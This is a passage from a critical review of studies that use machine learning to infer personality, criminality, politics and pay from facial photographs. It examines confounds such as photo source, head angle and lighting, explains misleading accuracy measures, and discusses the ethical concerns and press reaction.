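Finally, habitual expressions may leave lasting marks, such as frown lines on a person who has frowned for decades. In an eighteenth-century critique of physiognomy quoted by Andrews and colleagues, Lichtenberg objected that some people's skin wrinkles after fewer repetitions of a movement than other people's. That would weaken the link between expressions and wrinkles without removing it. If this explanation is right, predictions should be better for older people, whose faces have had longer to change. The women in the sample were 28 on average and the men 33.

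All four explanations are about the face itself. A simpler one is that people took or chose their own photographs, and personality affects how they do this. Kachur and colleagues partly concede this. They describe an uploaded photograph as a "holistic behavioural act" and say they cannot separate the effects of makeup, angle and slight expressions from those of facial shape. The description of their public dataset is less careful, and calls the scores predictions "from face shape".

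There is good evidence that people's pictures reflect their personality in ways unrelated to bone structure. *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (Segalin et al., 2017) predicted self-assessed traits from profile pictures. According to a review, *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), the study found that agreeable people and extraverts favoured warm colours and that neurotic people tended to post pictures taken indoors, and a classifier using such features was right about 60% of the time. The same review describes a study of more than 66,000 Twitter users in which neurotic people tended not to show their faces at all. Cropped greyscale images contain no warm colours and little of the room, so these cues can't explain the Kachur result, but the images still show lighting, sharpness, the tilt of the head and part of the hair.

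This explanation is most plausible for conscientiousness. The researchers suggest that this trait was the easiest to predict because evolution favoured visible signs of a cooperative nature. But conscientious people are also more likely to follow instructions. The filters allowed the head to turn up to 30 degrees to either side, and accepted any picture that a commercial program rated at least 0.5 out of 1 for neutral expression. Someone who removed their makeup, found a well-lit spot and looked straight at the camera would have submitted a recognisably different picture from someone who uploaded whatever was on their phone.

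Age could also explain part of the correlation. Faces show age clearly, and people tend to become more conscientious as they get older. The participants were between 18 and 60, and the paper does not report correlations with age held constant. If age had a correlation of .2 with conscientiousness in this sample, a network that predicted conscientiousness from a perfect estimate of age alone would achieve a correlation of .2.

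Research on sexual orientation shows how much styling and camera angle can contribute to predictions from photographs. Andrews and colleagues discuss a classifier by Wang and Kosinski that identified sexual orientation from self-taken photographs with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women. Wang and Kosinski attributed much of this accuracy to fixed facial features, which they linked to hormones in the womb. Later critics traced it mainly to the angle of the camera and the head, and also to glasses, makeup and facial hair.

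### Classifiers that recognise where a photograph came from

A confound can be much stronger when the groups' photographs come from different sources. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2017) defend a program they had trained for their 2016 paper to recognise criminals from identity photographs. Their collection contained photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them labelled criminal. The best of four algorithms labelled 89.51% correctly, while always answering "non-criminal" would have scored 61%. Wu and Zhang had expected machine learning to refute physiognomy, but they took the result as evidence that physiognomy works.

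The police supplied or published all the photographs of criminals, and the researchers collected all the others from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would have been enough to separate the groups. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a dataset in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one.

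Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,721 images from each of two public collections, one of mugshots and one of ordinary photographs. They described each image only by the directions of the edges in small patches, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It assigned 95.86% of the rest to the right collection. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of these people criminal.

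This shows that a program can reach such an accuracy without learning anything about criminals. It does not prove that Wu and Zhang's program worked in the same way, since their two sets of identity photographs were probably more alike than mugshots and ordinary pictures. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any such study in which the images for each label come from a different source. They also describe a 2020 paper that reported 97% accuracy and broke this rule. All its "criminal" images were digitised prints of mugshots, while the others were photographs of live people, saved in a different file format. One of its authors told Bowyer and colleagues that the team had agreed to retract it.

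Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such problems. They gave the photographs random labels, retrained the program and got an accuracy of 48%, which they took as proof that the original result was not due to overfitting. The check shows that their testing procedure does not produce high scores when there is nothing to learn. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a photograph's label and its source, so a program that had learned only to recognise police photographs would score just as poorly.

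Their other checks are better. They added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to about 77%. They also ran algorithms on only the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, and the best reached 84%. Camera noise cannot explain the landmark result, but a slight smile could, because it moves the corners of the mouth, and two of the three features that best separated the groups were the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

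Wu and Zhang reply that they had excluded obvious smiles, and that Chinese colleagues saw no smiles in the composite "non-criminal" faces, only more relaxed expressions. They add that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites. This strengthens the objection, because people posing for a company website have a reason to look pleasant.

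They also conceded that they could not control for social class, and expected accuracy to fall if they did. They called it a "serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth. They said they opposed any practical use, and gave a base-rate calculation to show why. If 0.36% of people commit crimes and the program flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, a man it flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

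Studies of human judges have had the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could tell criminals from non-criminals, but the researchers had mixed mugshots with photographs of students on campus. In a later study with photographs from a single source, people did only slightly better than chance.

Kachur and colleagues avoided this problem because everyone in their study uploaded photographs in the same way, whatever their personality. That may be part of the reason their correlations are so much weaker than the results of the criminality studies. Another objection by Bowyer and colleagues is also weaker when applied to personality. They ask whether a man's photograph should count as a criminal's before he thinks of the crime, after he commits it, or only after his conviction. That question has no sensible answer, because a crime is an act and its definition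 depends on the law. Conscientiousness, however, is a lasting tendency, and a questionnaire gives everyone a score for it.

### Whether prediction reveals a cause

Andrews and colleagues include the Kachur study in their critique of modern physiognomy. They accept that such programs find real patterns and that these can hold for new people, but they object to how the patterns are interpreted. Some of the regularity in any dataset comes from the way researchers collected it, and the rest is usually compatible with many causes. A program's accuracy cannot show which cause is right. They also object that none of the studies they examine establishes construct validity.

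The causal objection succeeds because nothing in the study distinguishes between the possible sources of the .243 correlation. Genes, hormones, social treatment, habitual expressions, choice of photograph and age could produce it, alone or together. Training the same network on ten times as many uploaded photographs would allow a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not identify its source. The claim that the study confirms a link between personality and "individual facial appearance" is therefore true only if appearance includes lighting and head angle.

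But one of the criticisms is unfair. Andrews and colleagues write that the Kachur team saw "a potential biological basis" for the link between faces and personality. In the Kachur paper, this phrase refers to the theory that a single general factor underlies all five traits, and the team offers picture quality as an alternative explanation in the next sentence.

The objection about construct validity partly succeeds. The network learned to predict how people describe themselves. Andrews and colleagues point out that training on self-reports still relies on human judgement, contrary to the Kachur team's suggestion, because the participants judged themselves. People who present themselves favourably on a questionnaire may also choose favourable photographs, which would create a correlation even if neither reflected their behaviour. Ratings by friends or records of behaviour would help to test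 this, and the Kachur team recommends collecting them. But self-report questionnaires are a standard measure of the Big Five, so a correlation with them is at least some evidence that the network's scores are related to the traits.

Neither objection removes the correlation. A company that only wants to guess people's questionnaire answers from pictures they upload in similar circumstances can do slightly better than chance without knowing why. An insurer can charge drivers of red cars more without believing that red paint causes accidents, so Andrews and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that acting on a model's output always means accepting a causal interpretation.

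But the cause does determine whether the prediction will still work in other circumstances. A score that depends on lighting, unlike one based on bone structure, would probably fail on passport photographs, and also on selfies once applicants learned how to raise their scores. Researchers have since applied the same algorithm to photographs of business-school graduates, which required them to assume that it also works on pictures taken for another purpose.

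Andrews and colleagues also say that only evidence of a biological mechanism could establish a shared biological cause. Simpler studies could rule out many alternative explanations. For criminality, Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. For personality, researchers could photograph a few thousand people under identical conditions, ask them to upload their own pictures, and compare how strongly each set correlates with their questionnaire scores.

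### Studies with standardised photographs

No independent team is known to have repeated the Kachur study with standardised photographs. A few smaller studies come close.

In *Signatures of personality on dense 3D facial images*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) scanned the neutral faces of 834 Han Chinese volunteers in three dimensions. The volunteers also completed a Big Five questionnaire. Lighting and camera angle don't affect the facial shape recorded by the scans, so they are a good test of the biological explanations. According to a table in the Kachur paper, the correlations ranged from .11 to .21 for men and from −.06 to .11 for women. With about 400 people of each sex, the margin of error is about .10. The results for men suggest a faint signal, and those for women average almost exactly zero.

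The results differ most for conscientiousness in women, for which Hu and colleagues found −.06 and the Kachur team found .335. The higher figure could have come from the photographs rather than the faces, but there are other possible explanations. The Kachur team had more than 6,000 women to train on, and a model trained on a few hundred will usually predict less well. The scans may also omit informative details of the skin, and the two samples came from different countries.

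Anselmi, Noceti and colleagues (2019), in *Genuine personality recognition from highly constrained face images*, used 997 passport-style photographs of people with neutral expressions, pulled-back hair, and no glasses, jewellery or cosmetics. They conclude that a network can "accurately" estimate self-reported personality from such pictures. The paper does not support this because it reports only mean squared errors, such as 0.73 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the variance of the real scores, nobody can tell whether this is better than guessing the average score for everyone.

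To show that the errors are small, Anselmi and colleagues compare them with the network's error for sex, which is easy to recognise. That error was about 0.27, but they do not say how they coded sex. If they used 0 and 1, the network did worse than guessing the average for everyone, which would have given an error of 0.24. It did well if they used −1 and 1, because guessing would then have given 0.96. The network could also have used sex as a shortcut for predicting personality, because the same network handled both men and women, and their average scores differed on every trait except extraversion. For neuroticism, which was higher among the women, the network relied most on the jaw and the brow, which Anselmi and colleagues describe as the regions that differ most between the sexes.

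Moving faces might reveal more than still ones. Cai and Liu (2022), in *Identifying Big Five personality traits based on facial behavior analysis*, filmed 82 people introducing themselves and predicted their traits with correlations of .37 to .42. These are higher than the Kachur results but much less certain. With 82 people, a correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value from about .20 to .57, and these figures come from the best of five algorithms. Cai and Liu condensed 4,200 measurements per person to 25 or 30 before training.

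They had also tested whether simpler measurements of movement were related to personality. Comparing 280 measurements with five traits gave 1,400 correlations, of which about 70 should have been statistically significant by chance alone. Eight were significant, all for agreeableness. Because the measurements overlap heavily, the number that are significant by chance could vary a good deal, but the result gives no sign of a relationship.

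Kosinski and colleagues took the most carefully controlled photographs, but they studied political orientation rather than the Big Five. Their 591 participants wore identical black T-shirts, removed their jewellery, shaved off facial hair and wiped their faces until no makeup came off. They sat in a set position, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the political scores, an algorithm's predictions still correlated with the scores at .22, and human judges' at .21. For pictures of 3,401 politicians from three countries, the same model's correlation was about .13.

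If photographs this uniform contain weak information about politics, they might contain some about personality too. But researchers disagree about where the political information comes from. Kosinski and colleagues report that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Andrews and colleagues reply that tilting the head forward makes the chin look smaller and shifts the nose and lips downwards, which is how the liberals' faces differed. Participants had set their own chin angle, following a spoken instruction. If liberals and conservatives hold their heads differently, the photographs contain information about politics, but it comes from posture, which anyone can change. Andrews and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

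## Facial personality scores and the careers of MBA graduates

An employer might not care whether a facial score agrees with a questionnaire if it predicts who will do well at work. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) applied an updated version of the Kachur algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of about 97,000 people with a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree. They report that the resulting "Photo Big 5" scores predict graduates' pay, their job changes and the rank of their business school.

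The detailed results below come from the March 2025 draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues. The 2026 version adds an analysis of how well people's facial scores match their occupations. Its abstract omits the earlier statement that the scores are suitable for wide adoption in hiring.

### The photographs and the pay figures

The researchers began with 235,930 people who graduated from leading American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023 and started a job in the same year or the next. Of these, 146,326 had a profile picture. The software rejected about a quarter of the pictures for reasons such as overly uneven lighting or more than one face. Limiting the sample to people whose first job was in the United States left 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

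The Kachur team had by then expanded its data to 128,453 people, and it gave the researchers access to the new algorithm. The March draft still reports the accuracy of the original algorithm, whose scores correlated with questionnaire answers at .14 to .36. As Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out, none of the graduates took a personality test, so nobody knows how well the scores match questionnaire answers for LinkedIn photos, which are often smiling, professional portraits.

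The career data came from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles. Since profiles don't list pay, Revelio estimates it from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two people with the same job at the same firm would get much the same estimate even if one had negotiated a far higher salary, so the pay results reflect which jobs people hold. School rank and time spent with an employer come more directly from the profiles.

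### The regression

For each outcome, the researchers fitted a linear regression, separately for men and women:

*y* = α + α(school) + α(year) + β₁*A* + β₂*C* + β₃*E* + β₄*N* + β₅*O* + γ′*X* + ε

Here *y* is the outcome, such as the logarithm of starting pay. *A*, *C*, *E*, *N* and *O* are a person's facial scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness, in standard deviations. The terms α(school) and α(year) give each business school and graduation year its own baseline, so the model compares people who attended the same school and allows for differences between years. *X* contains the other controls, and ε is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't account for.

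*X* controls for race, age at graduation and its square, apparent age in the photograph, attractiveness, facial expression, glasses, blurriness, and the probability that someone had edited the picture. Software inferred most of these and estimated attractiveness from the photograph.

The researchers then multiplied each person's five scores by the fitted coefficients and added up the results. This total is what they mean by how "desirable" a personality is. For men's first pay, it is

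index = 0.005*A* + 0.004*C* + 0.017*E* + 0.004*N* − 0.006*O*

A man whose extraversion score is one standard deviation higher has about 1.7% higher estimated pay, other things equal. The index weights traits differently for each outcome, so which traits count as "desirable" also depends on the outcome. Extraversion raises the index for pay but lowers it for school rank, and neuroticism slightly raises the index for men's pay.

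This table compares the fifth of people with the highest index and the fifth with the lowest:

| Outcome | Men: top fifth compared with bottom | Women: top fifth compared with bottom |
|---|---|---|
| School rank, after controls | 2.6 places better | 6.6 places better |
| First pay, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| First pay, after all controls | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
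| Pay growth to the fifth year, after all controls | 2.2% higher | 2.4% higher |
| Time with first employer, after all controls | 20% longer | 37% longer |

### How much the scores predict

Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that "the vast majority of variation in labor outcomes remains unexplained". The five scores alone account for 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

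The draft does not give a comparable figure for pay, but it is possible to estimate one. If the index follows a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart. A gap of 4.3% therefore means that one standard deviation of the index is worth about 1.5% of pay. Pay itself varies far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.52 on the logarithmic scale, judging by the quartiles for men. The share of the variation that the index accounts for is

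(0.015 ÷ 0.52)² ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The figure for women is almost the same. Given two men who are alike on all the controls, the index would correctly pick the better-paid one about 51% of the time.

The researchers compare the facial gaps with other gaps in pay. Among men, the 4.3% facial gap is larger than the 3.5% gap between Black and White men in the sample. Among women, the facial gap is 4.7%, about two thirds of the 7.3% racial gap. But the size of the facial gap depends on which groups are compared. Comparing the top and bottom halves of men, rather than the top and bottom fifths, would reduce it to about 2.5%, less than the racial gap.

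The researchers also say that the facial scores matter more than attractiveness. For men, a one standard deviation increase in attractiveness goes with 1.4% higher pay. But this compares people at the extremes of the facial scores with people one standard deviation apart in attractiveness. The pay gap between the most and least attractive fifths of men would be about 3.9%, nearly as large as the gap for the five personality scores combined. For women it would be about 2%, so the researchers' conclusion holds for them.

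The comparison with education is the most misleading. The abstract of the 2026 version describes the predictive power of the scores as comparable to that of educational background, and the March draft equates the facial gap with a move of 9 places in the school rankings for men and 12 for women. But the ranking covers 110 schools, and adding school rank to the model raises the share of variation in pay it explains by 5.2 percentage points for men and 6.3 for women, roughly 50 times as much as adding the facial scores does.

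In reply to this kind of objection, Guenzel and colleagues argue that employers use many weak predictors, including school rank, because few better ones exist. A small advantage can be worth something to a firm that hires thousands of people. But pay is a cost to the employer, so a score that identifies people whom the market pays more does not necessarily identify people who do better work for the same salary.

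### How much of the gap is chance

Because the researchers chose the index weights to fit the same graduates they then compared, the top fifth would come out ahead even if the scores were random numbers. With *k* scores, *n* people and a standard deviation σ in whatever the controls leave unexplained, the typical gap from chance alone is about

gap = 2.8 × σ × √(*k* ÷ *n*)

The March draft reports no test of the weights on graduates who weren't used to fit them. This matters little for first pay because the sample is large. With five scores and σ of about 0.45, chance would produce a gap of about 1.1% for men and 1.7% for women. On new graduates, the gaps would probably shrink to about 4% for both sexes.

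The result for women's pay growth is much less certain. The standard errors in the draft imply that chance alone would typically produce a gap of 2.5% to 3%, which is more than the reported 2.4%. For men, chance would typically produce a gap of a little under 2%, and the reported gap is 2.2%.

The problem is worst in a smaller analysis of students from several top MBA programmes, for whom the researchers had grades and admissions test scores. The gap in first pay was 22% for 883 men and about 16% for 217 women, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for grades and test scores. They took this as evidence that academic ability does not explain the main result. But random scores would typically produce gaps of about 10% for that many men and 19% for that many women. None of the five coefficients for women was statistically significant, but two of those for men were, so the men's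 result is probably not all noise.

### What else a LinkedIn photograph shows

A graduate's career can affect their photograph. The researchers collected the data in 2023, so a graduate of 2005 may have uploaded their current profile picture long after starting their first job. The men looked 34 on average, although they had graduated at about 30. Someone who joined a bank may have a portrait by the bank's photographer, in the bank's preferred lighting and pose. Since Revelio estimates pay partly from the employer's identity, an algorithm that recognised that style would predict the pay estimate.

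Photographs also show signs of social class, such as good dental work and an expensive haircut. The controls do not include family background, which may affect both the school a person attends and the jobs they hear about.

The results changed as the researchers added controls, which shows how much other information the scores contain. With controls for graduation year and race, the gap in men's first pay was 10.9%, but it fell to 4.6% once the model also included attractiveness and the features of the image. More than half of the apparent effect of "personality" therefore could not be distinguished from the effects of attractiveness, smiling, apparent age or picture sharpness. Men with higher agreeableness scores appeared to have attended slightly worse schools before the researchers controlled for race, and slightly better ones afterwards.

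The remaining gap may still reflect these influences, because the software that inferred race was often wrong. In the group with university records, its classifications correlated with students' own descriptions at .77 for Black students and only .51 for Hispanic students. When a control is imprecise, a facial score can capture part of what the control missed.

To test whether the algorithm is sensitive to smiling, the researchers ran it on laboratory photographs of 65 people with neutral and happy faces. Scores varied less than a third as much between pictures of the same person as between different people, which is good evidence against the scores mainly reflecting a passing smile. But the test doesn't rule out an effect of hairstyle or lighting, which the laboratories kept as constant as possible, or of attractiveness, ethnicity or other lasting features of a face.

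### Why predicting pay does not validate the label

Recruiters at consulting firms might like a certain kind of face, perhaps one that looks confident, and make better offers to people who have it. If the algorithm also gives these faces high extraversion scores, the scores would predict pay even if these people were no more extraverted than anyone else. The scores would then have criterion validity, because they predict an outcome, but not construct validity, because they do not measure the trait they are named after.

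This is a realistic possibility, because faces influence decisions about people. Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game* describes how people tend to pick the more competent-looking face for a chief executive and the more masculine-looking one for a security guard. In *The look of success*, a study of start-up funding, Alekseeva, Dalla Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that even experienced investors rely on founders' facial cues.

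Alekseeva and colleagues also found that the cues predicted later success, including whether a company was acquired or became a "unicorn", a private company valued at a billion dollars or more. They conclude that the cues are imperfect but informative. But investors set the valuation that makes a company a unicorn. If they favour certain faces, founders with those faces will be more successful by this measure, and the preference will seem justified. The same could happen to MBA graduates, whose jobs depend on a series of people who have seen their faces.

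The size of the association does not settle the question. The index has a correlation of only about .03 with men's pay. If a facial score predicts pay solely because it partly measures a trait, then

*r*(score, pay) = *r*(score, trait) × *r*(trait, pay)

If the facial score correlates with the trait at .243, the Kachur team's average, the trait itself would have to correlate with pay at about .12 to produce the score's correlation of about .03 with pay. That is quite plausible. But attractiveness also correlates with men's pay at about .03, so a score that recorded some other aspect of appearance could predict pay equally well without measuring personality.

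The researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking several thousand of the graduates to fill in a personality questionnaire. If the facial scores predict pay because they measure personality, they should add little to a model that already includes a good direct measure of it. If employers are instead rewarding a look, the scores should predict pay just as well with that measure included. A further test would use outcomes that people's reactions to a face can't affect, such as the accuracy of written forecasts.

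Peng and Feng (2024), in *The Value of AI-Inferred Facial Personality Traits*, moved in this direction by studying the performance of Chinese financial analysts. They found that performance rose with facial conscientiousness and fell with facial neuroticism. However, they plan to check the reliability of the facial scores only in future work, so their result has the same gap.

### The evidence that the scores reflect personality

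Guenzel and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the label. For 273 students, they had both a LinkedIn photograph and a university directory photograph taken eight years earlier on average. Students whose directory score was 0.10 higher tended to have a LinkedIn score about 0.06 to 0.07 higher. The scores are too stable to depend mainly on one day's lighting or haircut.

The researchers also fitted lines forced through zero and obtained slopes of .93 to .96. These slopes mean very little, though they look more impressive, because all the scores average about 0.5 and vary only modestly around it. Pairing photographs of unrelated people would also give a slope of about .95.

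A measure of personality must be stable, but attractiveness and bone structure are stable too. Some of the scores' stability is probably also built into the algorithm, as in the original Kachur study.

The facial personality scores correlated only weakly with grades and test scores, averaging .06 for men and .09 for women in absolute value. The largest correlation was −.30, between extraversion and the mathematical part of the admissions test among women. The researchers see the weak correlations as an advantage, because an employer would learn nothing new from a score that duplicated grades. The weak correlations also make it less likely that the algorithm is picking up academic ability. But top schools select students partly on grades, so grades vary less there, which tends to weaken their correlations with anything else.

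The results for conscientiousness are particularly hard to interpret. Questionnaire studies find that conscientious students do better academically, but the facial score for conscientiousness had correlations of only −.09 to .09 with grades. This could mean that the score doesn't measure conscientiousness, or that it measures it only weakly. If real conscientiousness had a correlation of .2 with grades, a facial score that had a correlation of .35 with real conscientiousness would be expected to have a correlation of just .07 with grades. The sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

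The best evidence that the facial scores measure personality is that their correlations partly resemble those found in questionnaire research. Higher conscientiousness scores are associated with better schools and higher extraversion scores with worse ones, as in earlier studies of academic performance. Both traits are associated with higher pay for men, which is consistent with a 1991 review of job performance. People with higher agreeableness and conscientiousness scores also stay longer with their first employer, which is consistent with a 2008 review of staff turnover. There is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary measure of appearance to reproduce these patterns.

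The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. The researchers rescaled each set of results so that its largest coefficient was 1. This makes the patterns comparable but hides how small the facial coefficients are. They describe conscientiousness as a strong predictor of men's pay, but its coefficient loses statistical significance once the model compares men from the same school. For women, conscientiousness is associated with slower pay growth. Agreeableness is associated with better schools for men and worse schools for women.

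It is also hard to tell which trait is responsible for a result. Among men, the facial scores for extraversion and openness correlate at .74, so they overlap heavily, yet the model gives them opposite effects on pay. The scores for conscientiousness and openness correlate at .64 among men and −.31 among women. A real sex difference this large seems unlikely, and the Kachur team trained a separate network for each sex, so the labels may refer to rather different things in men and women.

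The same question applies to the job-matching analysis in the 2026 version. *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, from the business school where Guenzel and Kogan teach, explains that the researchers linked descriptions of occupations to the personalities they call for. People tended to work in occupations that suited their facial scores, and those with a better match earned more than others in the same type of occupation. Frantz's *Your job matches your personality* describes a similar finding from a 2017 questionnaire study of 8,458 workers, in which people whose traits fitted their jobs tended to earn more.

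A match between faces and occupations is more persuasive than a simple link with pay, because general attractiveness would presumably help in every occupation. But recruiters may prefer different faces for different jobs. If they favor outgoing-looking people for sales and serious-looking people for accounting, faces will match occupations and the best matches may earn the most, whatever the workers' personalities.

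### The researchers' warnings and the public response

Guenzel and colleagues say that they are not advocating the use of the scores to screen job applicants. They call inferring personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it judges individuals by features that they can hardly change. A firm could adjust an algorithm to give equal results for different races and sexes, but the researchers consider that the easier problem. They ask whether it would be ethical to reject some white men because their faces predict a less desirable personality than other white men's faces do. They also worry that people would have less reason to work on their personalities if the improvement didn't show in their faces.

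This warning assumes that the scores measure personality. If they instead measure a look that employers already favour, screening with them would strengthen an existing prejudice and make it seem scientific. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers are also concerned that relying on facial features could reinforce biases.

Successive drafts have become more cautious. *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, an earlier abstract, said the scores had the potential to be widely adopted in hiring and promotion. In a preliminary draft from November 2024, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues wrote that conscientiousness "significantly boosts initial compensation for women". The March 2025 draft says only that the two are related. Its abstract still called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", which fits poorly with the disclaimer in the text. The 2026 abstract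 mentions only new academic insights as a benefit and treats industry's growing use of such scores as an ethical concern.

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the paper impressive and "somewhat of a comeback for physiognomy". It also concedes that, because the method is machine learning, nobody can describe the five traits in simple terms, which is close to conceding that they might not be personality traits.

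Press criticism focused on the history of the idea. Doctorow (2025), in *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities*, classed the study as "digital phrenology", a reference to the old practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. Gizmodo objected more specifically that the researchers had inferred nearly everything, including personality, pay, race and attractiveness. It also accused them of concluding that the technique was discriminatory and then using it anyway. This accusation is a little unfair, since studying a technique that companies might adopt is different from using it to reject applicants.

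Some coverage overstated the findings. Wilkins (2025), in *Scientists Say Their AI System Can Scan Your Face*, wrote that openness indicates a person is unlikely to be paid well. In the March draft, an openness score one standard deviation higher is associated with 0.6% lower estimated pay for men and slightly higher estimated pay for women.

No psychologist is known to have published a reply to this study. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, a more general critique of AI physiognomy from the McGill Office for Science and Society, acknowledges that attractive people might get more attention and become more extraverted as a result. Looks and personality would then have a real but minimal connection, and a score could reflect both.

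A column in *The Economist* discussed the study in November 2025. Chandler (2026), in *Strategic CSR*, a newsletter on corporate responsibility, quotes the column's argument that firms would have "a strong incentive" to analyse faces if doing so revealed something about applicants without discriminating on protected grounds. The column noted that employers already favour tall people, and that some might consider facial analysis fairer than rewarding educational attainment. It also reported that the researchers were examining whether faces can help lenders predict who will repay a loan, which might help people who have no credit history. Repayment would be a somewhat better test than pay, because a person's face has less influence on whether they repay a loan than on whether a recruiter makes them an offer. But repayment would still depend on income, and therefore on how employers had responded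 to the person's face.

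## Models that learn strangers' first impressions

Unlike the Kachur algorithm, which learned from people's descriptions of themselves, many models that score personality from video learn from strangers' impressions of the person on screen. The largest public dataset for training such models is ChaLearn First Impressions, the 10,000 short YouTube clips described earlier. Multimodal language models now make similar judgements without special training.

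### How strangers labelled the clips

The collection dates from a 2016 competition, which Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe in *ChaLearn LAP 2016*. They cut the clips from 3,060 videos on 2,764 YouTube channels and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the speakers. They had considered giving people personality questionnaires, but decided the results would be biased and variable and that they could not interview enough people.

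Each worker watched two clips and imagined screening job candidates for a fast-growing company. The worker then chose which person seemed more friendly (for extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organised (conscientiousness), comfortable (the opposite of neuroticism) and imaginative (openness), and which one they would rather interview. A single question measured each trait, whereas the Kachur questionnaire had 75 items for the same five traits.

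The workers compared 321,684 pairs, so each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons. To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It assumes that the chance of a worker choosing person *j* over person *i* depends only on the difference between their scores, *s*:

P(*j* chosen over *i*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

If the scores are equal, each person has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if *j* scores one point higher, *j*'s chance rises to 73%. An algorithm found the scores that best fit all the choices, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

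Comparing pairs reduces the effect of how harshly each worker judges, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two people seems friendlier. But it can't remove a prejudice that most workers share. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of these labels that found workers preferred to interview younger women and older men.

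The 2017 competition added the interview choice as a target. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that the five trait scores account for 91% of the variation in the interview scores. The workers may have based their interview choices on the traits, or a general liking for one of the two people may have influenced every answer, since they answered all six questions on the same screen.

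### What an accuracy of 0.91 means

Researchers usually report results on these clips as

accuracy = 1 − average size of the error

where the error is the difference between the predicted score and the label. The winners of the second round in 2016 scored 0.913, according to the organisers' forum post *Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing* (vponcel, 2016). In 2017 the best scores for the five traits were between 0.914 and 0.921. *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025) still uses the same collection and a measure common in such competitions.

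Most of the labels are close to the middle of the scale, so a program that ignored the video and gave everyone the average label would score about 0.88, the figure that Pérez Principi and colleagues use as a baseline. A score of 0.91 does not mean that 91 out of 100 answers were right. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), a review of 218 studies, warns that even other reviews have confused this measure with the share of cases classified correctly.

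Five invented clips show how this works:

| Label | Average for everyone | Error | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| **Average error** | | **0.12** | | **0.09** |
| **"Accuracy"** | | **0.88** | | **0.91** |

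The average guess cannot distinguish any of these people from one another, yet it scores only 0.03 less than the model.

Pérez Principi and colleagues argue that small gains on this scale are meaningful, and they have a point. Going from 0.88 to 0.91 removes a quarter of the error. Ponce-López and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in the labels that a program's predictions accounted for, and it was 0.45 for the winners of the first round in 2016. If the labels follow a bell curve, the average error should be

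0.12 × √(1 − R²) = 0.12 × √0.55 ≈ 0.09

which again gives an accuracy of 0.91. An R² of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of about .67, so the winning program would put nearly three quarters of pairs in the right order. It predicted strangers' impressions far better than the Kachur networks predicted questionnaire answers, although it had sound and moving pictures to work with.

The measure also gives developers little reason to predict unusual people's scores accurately. *Enhancing Apparent Personality Trait Analysis with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (Fodor, Saboundji and Lőrincz, 2024) explains that models trained on these clips tend to predict scores near the average because this keeps the error low. The paper's own method, designed to handle extreme scores better, reduced the average error by 0.0033. An employer looking for the most conscientious applicants would care mainly about the extremes,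 where such models are weakest.

Even the gain over 0.88 may be partly due to how the organisers divided the clips. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) reports that 83% of the test clips come from videos that also supplied 46% of the training clips. A network could therefore do well on many test clips by recognising a person or background it had already seen with a similar label.

### Whether strangers agree and whether they are right

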